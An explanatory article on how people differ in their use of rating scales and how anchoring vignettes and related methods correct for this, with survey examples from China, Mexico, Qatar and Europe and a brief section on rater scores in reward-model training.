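# Differences in how people use rating scales, and anchoring-vignette corrections

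## What it means to use a rating scale differently

Researchers who study happiness, health or political opinion often ask people to mark a point on a response scale, such as a line from 0 to 100. Two people who are equally happy can choose different points, one reporting 70 and the other 80. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* and observe that most research on self-reported well-being tacitly assumes that a 70 means the same thing whoever reports it. The way a person turns a judgement into a point on the scale is called scale use, and differences between people in how they do this are called scale-use heterogeneity. To correct for these differences, survey researchers ask everyone to rate some of the same items. They first used anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of hypothetical people,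 and later used other calibration questions, whose true answer is the same for everyone. The same problem arises when developers train AI systems on scores that people give to the systems' outputs.

A person's reporting function is the rule that leads from their actual state to the number they report. Oswald proposed the term in *On the Curvature of the Reporting Function* (2008), writing h for actual happiness and r(h) for reported happiness. Researchers see only r(h), so if one person reports 10 points more than another, they cannot tell from the two numbers whether the gap comes from h, from r or from both. Because nobody can yet measure h directly, Benjamin and colleagues choose a reference rater, in practice the average respondent, and work out what that rater would have reported in each person's state. They use this common-scale rating, w, in place of h.

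### Shifts, stretches and thresholds

If a straight line translates one person's ratings into another's, two numbers describe each person. The shift is how high their ratings sit, and the stretch is how widely they spread. With 60 as the centre, which is about where Benjamin and colleagues put it for their sample of American online workers, the report is

r = 60 + shift + stretch × (w − 60).

A person with a shift of 10 and a stretch of 1 reports 80 where the reference rater reports 70. A person with no shift and a stretch of 1.5 reports 90 where the reference rater reports 80, and 30 where the reference rater reports 40.

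Many surveys offer a handful of categories instead of a line. On these surveys, people can differ in their thresholds, the points on the underlying quantity at which they move from one category to the next. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, illustrate this with a questionnaire on which people can describe their age only as elderly, middle-aged, young adult or child. In a country with low life expectancy, "elderly" may begin at 40, so a 45-year-old there would tick "elderly" while a 45-year-old American would tick "middle-aged". A researcher comparing the answers could easily misjudge which country's respondents are older.

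Differences in scale use distort some statistics more than others. Suppose five towns each have three residents, whose ratings on a common scale would be 40, 60 and 80. The towns are equally happy and equally unequal, and differ only in how their residents use the scale. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures inequality.

| Scale use in the town | Reports | Average | Variance |
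|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference rater | 40, 60, 80 | 60 | 267 |
| Shift of 10 | 50, 70, 90 | 70 | 267 |
| Stretch of 1.5 | 30, 60, 90 | 60 | 600 |
| Four categories, thresholds at 25, 50 and 75 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Four categories, thresholds at 25, 50 and 90 | 2, 3, 3 | 2.67 | 0.22 |

The shift creates a 10-point difference between two towns in identical states but does not change inequality within the town. The stretch more than doubles the variance. It leaves the average unchanged only because these residents are centred on 60; residents at 60, 70 and 80 would report 60, 75 and 90, making their average 5 points too high. Moving a single threshold makes the last town look both less happy and more equal than the one above it, and no combination of one shift and one stretch describes that change exactly.

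When people in the same town use the scale differently, shifts also distort measured inequality. If three people are all at 60 and have shifts of −10, 0 and 10, they report 50, 60 and 70. The average is still correct, but all of the measured inequality comes from the shifts.

Shifts cancel in the average across the whole population because they are measured relative to the average respondent and so sum to zero by definition, but they need not cancel within groups such as women or the old. Stretches need not cancel even across the whole population. Benjamin and colleagues show that the error in a raw average equals the covariance between people's stretches and their common-scale ratings. For example, suppose one person at 80 on the common scale has a stretch of 1.5 and reports 90, while another at 40 has a stretch of 0.5 and reports 50. Their reports average 70, but their common-scale ratings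 average 60. In the researchers' data, the variance of well-being fell by more than half once they allowed for both scale use and random response error, so scale use accounts for only part of that drop.

### Differential item functioning

Survey researchers often call the problem differential item functioning (DIF), a term from educational testing. A test question has DIF if equally able people from different groups have unequal chances of answering it correctly. According to King and colleagues, testers adopted the term in place of "item bias", partly to sidestep the politics of score differences between racial groups. A group that knows more algebra will do better on a perfectly fair algebra question. Specialists call this kind of difference impact, and Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, distinguish it from DIF. They also distinguish uniform DIF, where the gap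 between groups in the log-odds of a correct answer is the same at every level of ability, from non-uniform DIF, where the gap changes with ability. Uniform DIF resembles a shift in how people use a rating scale, and non-uniform DIF resembles a stretch.

In surveys, differential item functioning (DIF) means that people at the same underlying level give different answers to the same question. Unlike a test item, a question such as "How much say do you have in government?" has no correct answer, and the comparison is usually between individuals, not just between predefined groups. King and colleagues locate DIF in the response categories, because people may understand the question the same way and still disagree about what counts as "a lot of say". A tester can delete a faulty item and keep the others, but a researcher interested only in a single question about life satisfaction can't drop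 that question.

Both fields need an anchor, something that works the same way for everyone, and a wrong anchor causes errors that can't be detected from the data. Wallin and Huang give an example with five test questions. For people of equal ability, the log-odds of a correct answer differ between two groups by 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so three questions are fair and two favour the second group. An analyst who mistakenly picks the fifth question as the anchor sets its difference to zero. The five differences become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and the second group's estimated average ability rises by 0.8. The three fair questions now appear to favour the first group, while the fifth appears fair. Both sets of values predict exactly the same answers, so testing more people would not reveal the mistake.

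### Response styles

Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied the same differences by cataloguing habits that people carry from question to question. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, in *Response Styles in Survey Research*, define acquiescent responding as a tendency to agree with items whatever their content. On a scale where high numbers mean agreement, this is an upward shift. Extreme responding, a preference for the highest and lowest categories, corresponds to a stretch above 1, and midpoint responding, a preference for the middle category, to a stretch below 1. The match is approximate, since the answers of someone who ticks only the end boxes don't follow a straight line.

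Answers to unrelated questions can correlate because some people tend to give high ratings whatever the question. In a study that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas review, consumers' health consciousness correlated at 0.28 with their ethnocentrism, for no evident theoretical reason. The correlation fell to 0.02 after controlling for response styles. These styles were stable over a year in one study, and acquiescence was stable over four years in another. Demographic variables explained only 1.4% to 8.3% of the variation in styles within a Belgian sample. Between countries, national characteristics explained about 63% of the differences in acquiescence and 75% of those in extreme responding, so response styles are especially likely to distort international rankings of happiness or trust.

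### Equal steps and comparable numbers

An ordinal scale shows only order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they show that one runner beat another, but not by how much. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps also represent equal differences. Plant (2020) explains in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales* that if happiness ratings are merely ordinal, researchers may rank people by them but should not average them, and a sentence such as "average life satisfaction rose by one point" has no clear meaning.

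Whether one person's steps are equal and whether two people mean the same thing by a number are separate questions. Plant compares rating scales to measuring sticks. A stick may be bent, so that the step from 8 to 9 covers more happiness than the step from 5 to 6. Two people may also have straight sticks of different lengths, so that one person's point covers as much happiness as two of the other's. Plant uses "minimal cardinality" for cases where a one-point change represents the same change in happiness for both people, and "maximal cardinality" for cases where the levels match too. If two people each use equal steps and differ only by a shift, their scales have minimal cardinality. A researcher can compare their improvements but cannot tell from their ratings which of them is happier.

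Two people's reporting functions can also curve in the same way. Suppose one person reports ten times the square root of h, and another reports the same plus 10. Equal increases in h don't produce equal increases in either person's ratings, yet adding 10 to the first person's rating always gives the second's. Benjamin and colleagues found that treating people's ratings as linear functions of one another is a good approximation, but this doesn't show that anyone's reporting function is itself linear.

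Reported happiness rises with income at a slowing rate. This could mean that extra money brings less and less happiness, as many researchers had concluded, but Oswald worried that happiness could instead be rising steadily while people grew reluctant to mark points near the top of the scale. Oswald used height as a test case because it can be measured. At Warwick University, 219 students marked how tall they felt for their gender on a line from "very short" to "very tall", and Oswald's team then measured them. Within each sex, a straight line fitted the relationship between reported and measured height well, with correlations above 0.8.

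People's ratings of their own height appeared to rise linearly with their actual height, but the relationship differed between men and women. Men rated themselves 6.0 out of 10 on average and women 4.9, although the question told them to compare themselves with their own gender. Each extra centimetre added 0.26 points to a woman's rating and 0.20 to a man's. These gaps resemble a difference in shift and stretch, though the men in the sample may really have been taller for their sex. Height is also easier to judge than happiness, since people can see how tall others are, and Oswald left open whether the result would carry over.

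### Standardising each person's answers

The cheapest correction needs no new questions. The researcher takes a person's answers to many items, subtracts that person's own average and divides by their own standard deviation (the square root of the variance). Every shift and stretch disappears, and so does a good deal of real information. Suppose that three people use the scale exactly as the reference rater does, and that they rate their health, work, friendships and home as follows:

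- 80, 85, 90, 85
- 30, 35, 40, 35
- 20, 50, 80, 50

After standardisation, a contented person, a miserable person and a person with terrible health but wonderful friendships all have the same scores (−1.4, 0, 1.4 and 0). Benjamin and colleagues object that the method treats true differences in level and spread as if they were differences in scale use.

Economists who follow the same people over several years use a related technique, individual fixed effects, which compares each person with their own average over time. This removes a constant shift but not a stretch. Someone with a stretch of 1.5 whose state improves by 10 points still reports an improvement of 15. Nor does the technique correct for changes in a person's scale use between surveys. Another approach estimates response styles from a set of unrelated questions. It works only if the answers to those questions are related to the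 answer of interest only through scale use. Benjamin and colleagues doubt that this often holds for something as broad as life satisfaction, which is likely to correlate with most of what surveys measure.

### Earlier reference points

The alternative is to give respondents something in common to rate or refer to. Labels on the endpoints, such as "strongly disagree", are the oldest and most common method. King and colleagues say that labels help but are often not enough, because people can interpret them differently too. With the self-anchoring scale, which the psychologist Hadley Cantril used in the 1960s, respondents define the endpoints themselves. A researcher might ask them to name their most liberal and most conservative friends and then place themselves between the two. The answer depends on two extreme cases, which makes it less reliable, and the scale covers a narrower range of views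 for a person who knows no radicals than for a person who knows several.

The political scientists John Aldrich and Richard McKelvey found a better anchor in 1977: candidates for office, whom all voters can place on the same scale. Their model treats each placement as

reported position = shift + stretch × true position + error,

with a separate shift and stretch for each voter and one true position for each candidate. Having estimated a voter's shift and stretch from the candidates, the researcher subtracts the shift from the voter's self-placement and divides by the stretch. With two candidates and no error the arithmetic is short. Two voters both place themselves at 4, the middle of a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. One puts the Democrat at 3 and the Republican at 7, and the other puts them at 1 and 5. If the Democrat's true position is 0 and the Republican's is 1, the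 voter who answered 3 and 7 stands at (4 − 3)/(7 − 3) = 0.25, and the voter who answered 1 and 5 stands at (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. Two self-described moderates turn out to lean opposite ways.

*Using Bayesian Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling to Study Citizens' Ideological Preferences and Perceptions* (Hare, Armstrong and colleagues, 2014) found that liberals and conservatives in the 2012 American National Election Study both understated their distance from the centre, because liberals tended to place everyone too far right and conservatives too far left. Respondents' self-placements formed a bell curve around the centre. After correction for these differences, the peak flattened, and 44% of respondents were to the left of Barack Obama or to the right of Mitt Romney. In another survey, respondents also said whether they supported or opposed eight measures before Congress, a format that leaves little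 room for differences in scale use. There, 34% of self-described moderates fell in the most liberal or most conservative quarter, which supports this interpretation.

Jessee (2020) notes in *Estimating Individuals’ Political Perceptions While Adjusting for Differential Item Functioning* that the method assumes all respondents perceive the political figures identically. This assumption is the method's main weakness, because candidates have an incentive to appear different to different voters. King and colleagues warn that a candidate who succeeds in being "all things to all people" makes a biased reference point. Their vignettes replace politicians with invented people whose circumstances the researcher controls.

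### Scores and comparisons in reward models

Developers train a reward model on human judgements to give AI outputs a numerical score, then train the AI system towards outputs that score higher. If the judgements are scores, say 70 out of 100 for a chatbot's answer, each rater's shift and stretch enter the training data. Developers more commonly collect pairwise comparisons, in which a rater says which of two outputs is better without scoring either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) sets out the usual way of turning these comparisons into scores, the Bradley-Terry model. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives A about 73%. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, so comparisons can establish only differences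 between scores. A rater's shift and stretch don't affect a single comparison, because any reporting function that rises with quality puts the two outputs in the same order, but the comparison also doesn't record how strongly the rater prefers one output.

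## Political efficacy in China and Mexico: how anchoring vignettes work

In surveys for the World Health Organization in June 2002, interviewers asked 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 people in three parts of Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to deal with issues that interested them. Respondents could answer "no say at all", "little say", "some say", "a lot of say" or "unlimited say". The question measures what political scientists call political efficacy, and the Chinese respondents reported more of it than the Mexicans did.

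King and colleagues, who introduced anchoring vignettes with this case, did not believe the ranking. Mexicans had recently voted out the ruling party, the PRI, which left office peacefully. Outside observers had watched the election closely and widely accepted it as free and fair. China had limited forms of local democracy, but nothing comparable had happened there.

The interviewers had also described five invented people, all of whom lack clean drinking water:

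- Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to solve the problem and looks certain to win.
- Imelda and her neighbours are collecting signatures for a petition to the parties before an election.
- Jane could vote for an opposition party that promises to help, but the government is sure to win.
- Toshiro's local leaders could act, but they have said that industrial development matters more.
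- Moses cannot vote and feels that nobody in the government cares.

After each description, the interviewer asked how much say this person had, offering the same five answers. King and colleagues intended the descriptions to run from most say to least. When they adjusted the self-assessments for the vignette ratings, the ranking of the two countries reversed. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of Moses, who "suffers in silence". Someone in this group could still report "some say" if they rated Moses as having "a lot". Both surveys were pretests for larger national ones, so the result strictly applies only to the selected provinces, which the researchers chose to be roughly representative.

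Raw self-reports can also rank places in the wrong order on health. King and colleagues quote the economist Amartya Sen on Kerala, which has the highest literacy and longevity of any Indian state but also, by a wide margin, the highest rate of reported illness. People in Bihar have short lives and poor medical care, yet they report very little illness.

### Response consistency and vignette equivalence

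Moses's situation is the same for every respondent, so ratings of him, unlike self-assessments, should differ only because of scale use and random error. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide for survey researchers, expresses the correction as (DIF + A) − DIF = A, where DIF is the difference in scale use and A is the actual level. The subtraction works if two assumptions hold.

Response consistency is the assumption that, on a given question, each person uses the response categories the same way to rate themselves as to rate the people in the vignettes. The assumption allows two people to use the categories differently, and one person to use them differently for politics and for health. It fails if people who feel inferior to the characters set themselves a higher standard. Such a person might say that Alison has "a lot of say" but describe their own equal influence as "some say", and the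 correction would place them too low. The guide's example is the comedian Rodney Dangerfield, who complained of never getting any respect. Optimists would set themselves a lower standard, and the correction would place them too high.

Vignette equivalence is the assumption that everyone perceives the level in a vignette in the same way and on the same single dimension, apart from random error. It fails if some people think a vignette is about influence through elections and others think it is about influence through personal connections. King and colleagues found a failure of this kind while preparing health questions, when they considered describing a very fit person as someone who can run 20 kilometres. In pretests in sub-Saharan Africa, with some wordings and translations, people thought that anyone who would consider running so far must be peculiar or mentally ill, and so less healthy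 than someone who could run only 5 kilometres.

The guide argues that the correction will usually help even when response consistency holds only roughly. If a person's bias is DIFs for themselves and DIFv for the vignettes, the correction leaves an error of DIFs − DIFv, which should be smaller than DIFs because the same person gave both answers. This is plausible but not guaranteed. If the biases are 10 points for oneself and 6 for the vignettes, the error shrinks to 4, but if they are 10 and 25, it grows to 15 and changes sign. The argument also leaves out vignette equivalence. If someone uses the scale normally but perceives Moses as 8 points better off than other people do, the correction will wrongly subtract 8 points from their self-assessment.

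Much of the practical advice follows from these assumptions. King and colleagues want each vignette to describe concretely how much say the person has, and otherwise to let respondents imagine someone like themselves. Where possible, they change the names to suit the respondent's sex and culture. They don't ask respondents to imagine themselves in the situation because, according to the guide, people in many cultures react superstitiously or too optimistically when asked to picture bad things happening to them. The self-assessment comes first, because hearing about Moses might change how people see their own position. The vignettes follow in random order, since people who hear them from best to worst may put one in each category.

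### Placing a person among the vignettes

The simplest correction replaces a person's self-assessment with a code for its position among that person's own vignette ratings. If y is the self-assessment and z1, z2, …, zJ are the ratings of J vignettes from lowest to highest, the code is 1 when y is below z1, 2 when y equals z1, 3 when y lies between z1 and z2, and so on up to 2J + 1 when y is above zJ.

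This example uses two invented respondents, Wei and Rosa, and only the vignettes of Jane and Alison. Answers range from 1 ("no say at all") to 5 ("unlimited say").

| | Jane | Alison | Self | Code (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Rosa | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Wei reports "some say" and Rosa only "little say", but Wei places himself below Jane, while Rosa places herself above Jane. If Jane's position is the same for both of them, Rosa has more say than Wei. This conclusion doesn't depend on where either of them puts their thresholds, or on whether their reporting functions are straight lines.

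King and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe the recoded answer as free of DIF, because the answer categories are coarse. Suppose Jane's actual level is 50 on a hidden scale. A respondent at 55 with a threshold at 52 rates themselves one category above Jane, so their code is 3. Another at 60, with thresholds at 45 and 70, gives themselves and Jane the same answer, so their code is 2. The second respondent has more say but gets the lower code, even though both assumptions hold perfectly. Wand (2013), in *Credible Comparisons Using Interpersonally Incomparable Data*, worked out the further assumptions that such comparisons need and proposed a different scale.

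### Ties and reversals

Many respondents give two vignettes the same rating or put them in the wrong order. Wand, King and Lau's *anchors*, a paper on software for analysing vignettes, lists all 13 possible orderings, including ties, of two vignette ratings and a self-assessment. When a respondent's answers meet the conditions for more than one code, the respondent gets the whole range from the lowest of those codes to the highest. The table gives an example of each case in which the vignettes are tied or reversed.

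| Jane | Alison | Self | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The person who answers 4, 2 and 3 rates themselves below Jane, which means code 1, but also above Alison, which means code 5. Their answers give no information about where they stand. Someone who ranks the vignettes in the wrong order still gets a single code if they rate themselves below both or above both.

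Reversals were common in Wand and colleagues' example, a survey on political freedom with 3,500 respondents and six vignettes. The researchers expected people to rate Kay, who publishes criticism of the government in newspapers and sees little risk of reprisal, as freer than Michael, who speaks his mind although he knows the authorities frown on it. About 24% of respondents did so, 32% reversed the order by rating Michael as freer, and 44% rated them the same. Of the 3,267 people who used at least two different categories for the vignettes, only 773 gave ratings with no reversals. Swapping Kay with Michael in the expected order, and two other characters with each other, raised the number to 1,246, still well under half.

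Reversals may mean that people understand a vignette differently, but random error alone also produces them when two vignettes are close together. King and colleagues therefore advise researchers to look for reversals that correlate with a measured characteristic, such as nationality. If Mexicans tend to put two vignettes in one order and Chinese respondents in the other, chance probably doesn't explain the difference.

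Researchers who want to compare whole populations must also decide how to count people with a range of codes. Leaving these people out distorts the results if they differ from the rest. In their original analysis, King and colleagues divided each person equally over the range, so someone with codes 2 to 4 counted as a third of a person at each code. King later called this "wrong, but simple" in his lecture slides, *Anchoring Vignettes for Interpersonally Incomparable Survey Responses* (2007).

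King and Wand (2006) proposed the replacement in *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*. They use a version of ordered probit, a standard statistical model for ordinal answers, to predict how likely each code is for a person with given characteristics, such as age and education. They then discard the codes outside the person's range and rescale the rest to add up to 100%. Suppose the predicted chances of codes 1 to 5 are 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and the person's range is 2 to 4. The three remaining chances add up to 80%, so the person counts as 25% at code 2, 50% at code 3 and 25% at code 4. People with a single code keep it whatever the model predicts, which limits the error a bad model can introduce.

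### Choosing informative vignettes

A vignette about someone who ran two marathons last week is almost useless in a survey of mobility, since nearly everyone will rate themselves lower. King and Wand look for vignettes that spread people as evenly as possible over the codes. They measure the spread by entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of people at each code. Entropy is zero if everyone has the same code and reaches its maximum, ln(2J + 1) for J vignettes, if all codes are equally common. Some people have a range of codes, so one version of the calculation assigns them to whichever codes make the entropy lowest. This gives the worst case, in which the vignettes separate people as little as is consistent with their answers. Researchers can ask many vignettes in a pretest, compute the entropy for every subset and keep a good subset for the main survey.

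Using more vignettes is not always better. In the political freedom survey, a set of four left 1,013 people with a range of codes and had a worst-case entropy of 1.90. Dropping the vignette about Michael cut the number of such people to 532 and lowered the entropy only to 1.85, close to the maximum of 1.95 for three vignettes. With all six vignettes, different ways of counting ranges gave quite different results for East Asia and Oceania, but with three the results were nearly the same. King and colleagues usually used five to seven vignettes, but found that most of the benefit came from the first two or three if these were close to where respondents placed themselves.

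### Two vignettes and a straight line

The codes give only an order. To measure distances, researchers need a stronger assumption about reporting functions. King and colleagues show the simplest one by putting two vignettes in the place of the two candidates in the Aldrich-McKelvey model, again without error. If a person's straight line has starting point a and slope b, their actual level is μ and the levels of two vignettes are θ1 and θ2, then

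y = a + bμ

z1 = a + bθ1

z2 = a + bθ2.

The units of the hidden scale are arbitrary, so the lower vignette can be at 0 and the higher at 1. Then z1 = a and z2 = a + b, which means that b = z2 − z1. Putting these into the first equation and solving for μ gives

level = (y − z1) / (z2 − z1).

Someone who rates Moses at 50, Alison at 90 and themselves at 60 has a level of (60 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.25. Someone who rates Moses at 20, Alison at 70 and themselves at 50 has a level of (50 − 20)/(70 − 20) = 0.6, despite a lower self-rating. People who rate themselves below Moses get a negative level.

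With only two vignettes, the formula fits any answers, so the data can't be used to test it. A third vignette makes a test possible. If the first person rates Jane at 70, her level is 0.5, and the second person should rate her at 45. If the second person rates her at 60 instead, which implies a level of 0.8, then at least one of the two reporting functions is not a straight line, the two people perceive the vignettes differently, or their answers contain errors. Errors matter most for people who rate the first two vignettes almost alike. If someone rates Moses and Alison only 5 points apart, a 5-point error in their self-rating moves their level by a full unit, the distance between the two characters.

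### A model in which thresholds vary

Real answers contain errors and come in a handful of categories. King and colleagues' main model allows for both. It extends ordered probit, which normally assumes that everyone has the same thresholds, in these steps:

1. A respondent's actual level, μ, depends on characteristics X such as country, age, sex and education: μ = Xβ. If the survey has several self-assessment questions on the same subject, the model adds a random term for each individual.
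2. The respondent perceives this level with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1.
3. The respondent chooses category k if the perceived level lies between thresholds τ(k−1) and τ(k).
4. The thresholds also depend on characteristics, V, which may be the same ones as in X. The first threshold is τ(1) = γ(1)V. Each later one is higher by a positive amount, τ(k) = τ(k−1) + exp(γ(k)V), so thresholds can't cross.
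5. Vignette j has the level θ(j) for everyone. Respondents perceive it with a normally distributed error and turn it into a category using the thresholds from step 4.

The fifth step contains both assumptions. Vignette equivalence means that θ(j) doesn't vary between respondents, and response consistency means that the coefficients γ are the same for vignettes and self-assessments.

Without vignettes, the model would have almost no information to distinguish a higher level of efficacy in China from lower thresholds. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50% of Mexican and 84% of Chinese respondents rate Moses above "no say at all", and that errors in perceiving Moses have a standard deviation of 1. The Mexican threshold between "no say" and "little say" must then be at Moses's level, and the Chinese threshold 1 unit lower. Now suppose that 50% of Mexican and 69% of Chinese respondents rate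 themselves above "no say at all". The average Mexican respondent is then at the Mexican threshold, which is Moses's level. The average Chinese respondent is half a unit above the Chinese threshold, and so has half a unit less say than the average Mexican respondent, even though the Chinese respondents report more.

In an ordinary ordered probit with controls for age, sex and education, Chinese respondents' estimated political efficacy was 0.67 units higher than Mexicans'. In the model with vignettes, it was 0.36 units lower, with a standard error of 0.09. The Chinese respondents' first threshold was 1.06 units lower than that of comparable Mexicans. Their other thresholds were also lower, but by different amounts, so a single shift would not have captured the difference. The coefficients imply that the category "a lot of say" covered about 1.9 times as wide a range of actual say in China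 as in Mexico, while "little say" covered only about 0.85 times as wide a range.

The model did not constrain the order of the five vignettes, yet their estimated levels matched the order King and colleagues intended, from 1.28 for Alison to 0.62 for Moses. This is some evidence that respondents understood them as planned. But the levels are close together compared with the errors people make in perceiving them, which have an estimated standard deviation of 0.79. If those errors are independent, as the model assumes, about 28% of respondents would perceive Moses as having more say than Alison. Averages over hundreds of people can still be useful despite this much noise. A single person's position among the vignettes is much less certain, and the 40% of Chinese respondents below Moses is best taken as a rough figure.

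Because the thresholds depend on characteristics such as age and country, researchers can estimate them from some respondents and apply them to others who never heard a vignette. For example, they might ask each of four vignettes to a quarter of the sample, which adds only one question to the average interview. The recoding method can't save money this way because it requires each person's own vignette ratings.

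However, the model gives the same thresholds to everyone with the same recorded characteristics. If Wei sets unusually low standards for a Chinese man of his age and education, the model will overestimate his political influence. It is therefore better suited to comparing groups than to correcting one person's answer. King and colleagues considered letting thresholds vary randomly between individuals, but then the vignettes and self-assessments could not have been given to separate samples.

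### A comparison without a gold standard

King and colleagues acknowledge having no gold standard for political efficacy, an independent measure accurate enough to settle the question. They judged the correction by what they already knew about the two countries. According to the guide, the right ranking "could hardly be more obvious". Even if that is true, knowing which country should come first tests only the direction of the correction. It can't confirm that the gap is 0.36 units rather than 0.1 or 1, or that the method ranks individual Mexicans correctly.

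The results also depend partly on how the vignettes define political efficacy. Alison has a great deal of say because she can help vote a government out, and Moses has little because he can't vote. King and colleagues accept that they are measuring only the electoral side of efficacy, as their vignettes define it. A Chinese respondent might have had real influence through a local official and counted it when rating themselves. They would then be rating Moses on one kind of influence and themselves on another, and comparing the two ratings would mean little.

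The researchers did have an independent measure of eyesight. In surveys of 9,484 people in China and 1,183 in Slovakia, they asked how much difficulty people had in recognising someone they knew across the road, and gave half of the respondents an eye-chart test. The average test score was 10.8 in China and 8.0 in Slovakia, on a scale where 6 is normal vision and higher numbers are worse. Ordinary ordered probit showed practically no difference between the countries in self-reported vision. With the vignette model, estimated vision was 0.46 units worse in China, in agreement with the eye-chart test.

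The vision comparison is better evidence than the political one because the eye chart does not depend on anyone's opinion of the two countries. But it covers only two countries, and because the chart and the model use different units, it also tests only the direction of the difference. Vision is also easier to describe in a vignette than political influence. Researchers have since tested the two assumptions more directly, with mixed results.

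### Differences within Qatar

In the comparison of China and Mexico, country had a large effect on the thresholds, while age, sex and education had little. This might mean that scale use depends mainly on national culture and that researchers studying a single country can ignore it. Gengler and Mitchell (2016), in *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage*, examined this possibility in Qatar, whose citizens are unusually alike. They included vignettes about economic well-being and political efficacy in three nationally representative surveys between 2013 and 2015, to their knowledge the first use of the method in the Arab world.

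Gengler and Mitchell found that scale use varied with age, sex, education and social class among Qatari nationals, and that ignoring this variation led to misleading conclusions. Correcting only for nationality would therefore leave some comparisons distorted, such as those between richer and poorer Qataris. Like the finding about China and Mexico, this one depends on vignette equivalence. If richer Qataris picture the household in a vignette as worse off than poorer Qataris do, the difference in perception will appear in the model's estimates as a difference in thresholds.

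Scale use doesn't always differ much between countries. In *Anchoring Vignettes as a Diagnostic Tool for Cross-National (in)Comparability of Survey Measures*, Lin and Lee (2023) used vignettes to study how voters in nine European countries place themselves between left and right. They found relatively small differences in scale use.

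## Life satisfaction in Denmark and Italy: correcting answers about a whole life

A question about life satisfaction covers life as a whole, not one aspect of it such as political influence or eyesight. Answers differ widely even between similar countries. In one European survey, 64% of Danes but 16% of French people called themselves very satisfied with their lives. Angelini, Cavapozzi and colleagues (2014) used anchoring vignettes to find out how much of such gaps comes from differences in how people use the rating scale, in *Do Danes and Italians Rate Life Satisfaction in the Same Way?*

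Their 2011 working paper describes a sample of 5,606 people aged 50 or over in ten countries, who filled in a paper questionnaire as part of a large European survey of ageing in 2006 and 2007. They answered the question "How satisfied are you with your life in general?" on a five-point scale from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied". They then rated two invented people on the same scale:

- John is 63. His wife died two years ago and he still thinks about her a lot. His 4 children and 10 grandchildren visit regularly. He can make ends meet but has no money for extras, and heart problems recently forced him to stop working.
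- Carry is a 72-year-old widow with her own house, about €1,100 a month after tax and a large circle of friends. She plays bridge twice a week and often goes on holiday, but arthritis makes housework and gardening painful.

More than 90% of the Danes said they were satisfied or very satisfied, compared with just over 60% of the Italians. The Danes also rated Carry generously, with nearly 80% putting her in the top two categories, compared with fewer than 40% of the French.

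### Ten countries before and after correction

The researchers estimated one model in which everyone has the same thresholds and another, from King and colleagues, in which thresholds vary with people's characteristics. Both models control for age, education, health, wealth, family contact and many other characteristics, so the figures below compare people in each country with otherwise similar people in Germany. One unit is the standard deviation of the differences between individuals that these characteristics don't explain.

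| Country | Same thresholds for all | Thresholds vary |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Sweden | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Netherlands | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Belgium | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Germany | 0 | 0 |
| Spain | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Poland | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| France | −0.19 | 0.29 |
| Czech Republic | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| Italy | −0.46 | −0.08 |

After the correction, Denmark falls from first place to fifth and France rises from eighth to third. Italy moves up only one place, from tenth to ninth, but its gap with Denmark shrinks from 1.08 units to 0.13, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The Netherlands comes first and the Czech Republic last.

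The thresholds explain these moves. The median Danish respondent starts to say "satisfied" at −1.00 on the model's scale, the median Italian at −0.27 and the median French respondent at −0.07. When the researchers simulated everyone's answers with Danish thresholds, more than 95% of the answers in every country were "satisfied" or "very satisfied". With Italian thresholds, the share in Poland fell from about 96% to 60%. These simulations use each person's predicted level and leave out random variation, so they probably make people within a country look more alike than they are.

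Angelini and colleagues point out that the corrected ranking is closer to that of the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and national income. The rank correlation rises from 0.58 to 0.90. This is weak support for the correction, because there are only ten countries and seven or eight of them have almost the same index value. The models also adjust for differences in education, health, income and wealth between respondents, so it isn't obvious why the remaining differences should follow an index built from similar measures.

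### Work disability and satisfaction in the United States and the Netherlands

The economists Arie Kapteyn, James Smith and Arthur van Soest had earlier found a similar puzzle in health. Dutch people reported far more work disability than Americans, although most of the diseases the researchers compared were less common among the Dutch. In *Vignettes and Self-Reports of Work Disability* (2007), they asked respondents whether they had a health problem that limited the kind or amount of paid work they could do. Online panels in both countries also rated 15 vignettes, five each about pain, emotional problems and heart disease.

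Among people aged 51 to 64, the uncorrected model estimated work disability at 35.8% in the Netherlands and 22.7% in the United States. If the Dutch had used American thresholds, their rate would have been 28.3%. This reduces the gap from 13.1 percentage points to 5.5, so differences in scale use account for about 58% of the original gap.

The share of the gap that scale use explains depends heavily on the choice of vignettes. It is nearly 90% with only the vignettes about emotional problems, and less than a quarter with only those about heart disease. One of the emotional vignettes illustrates why, with 35% of Americans but only 12% of Dutch respondents saying that the person had no work limitation at all. Kapteyn and colleagues had expected the countries to differ more on the more subjective conditions. Their model with separate thresholds for each type of condition gave almost the same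 overall result as the main model. Even so, the difference in scale use between the Dutch and the Americans evidently varies by condition, so researchers can't measure it with just any vignette.

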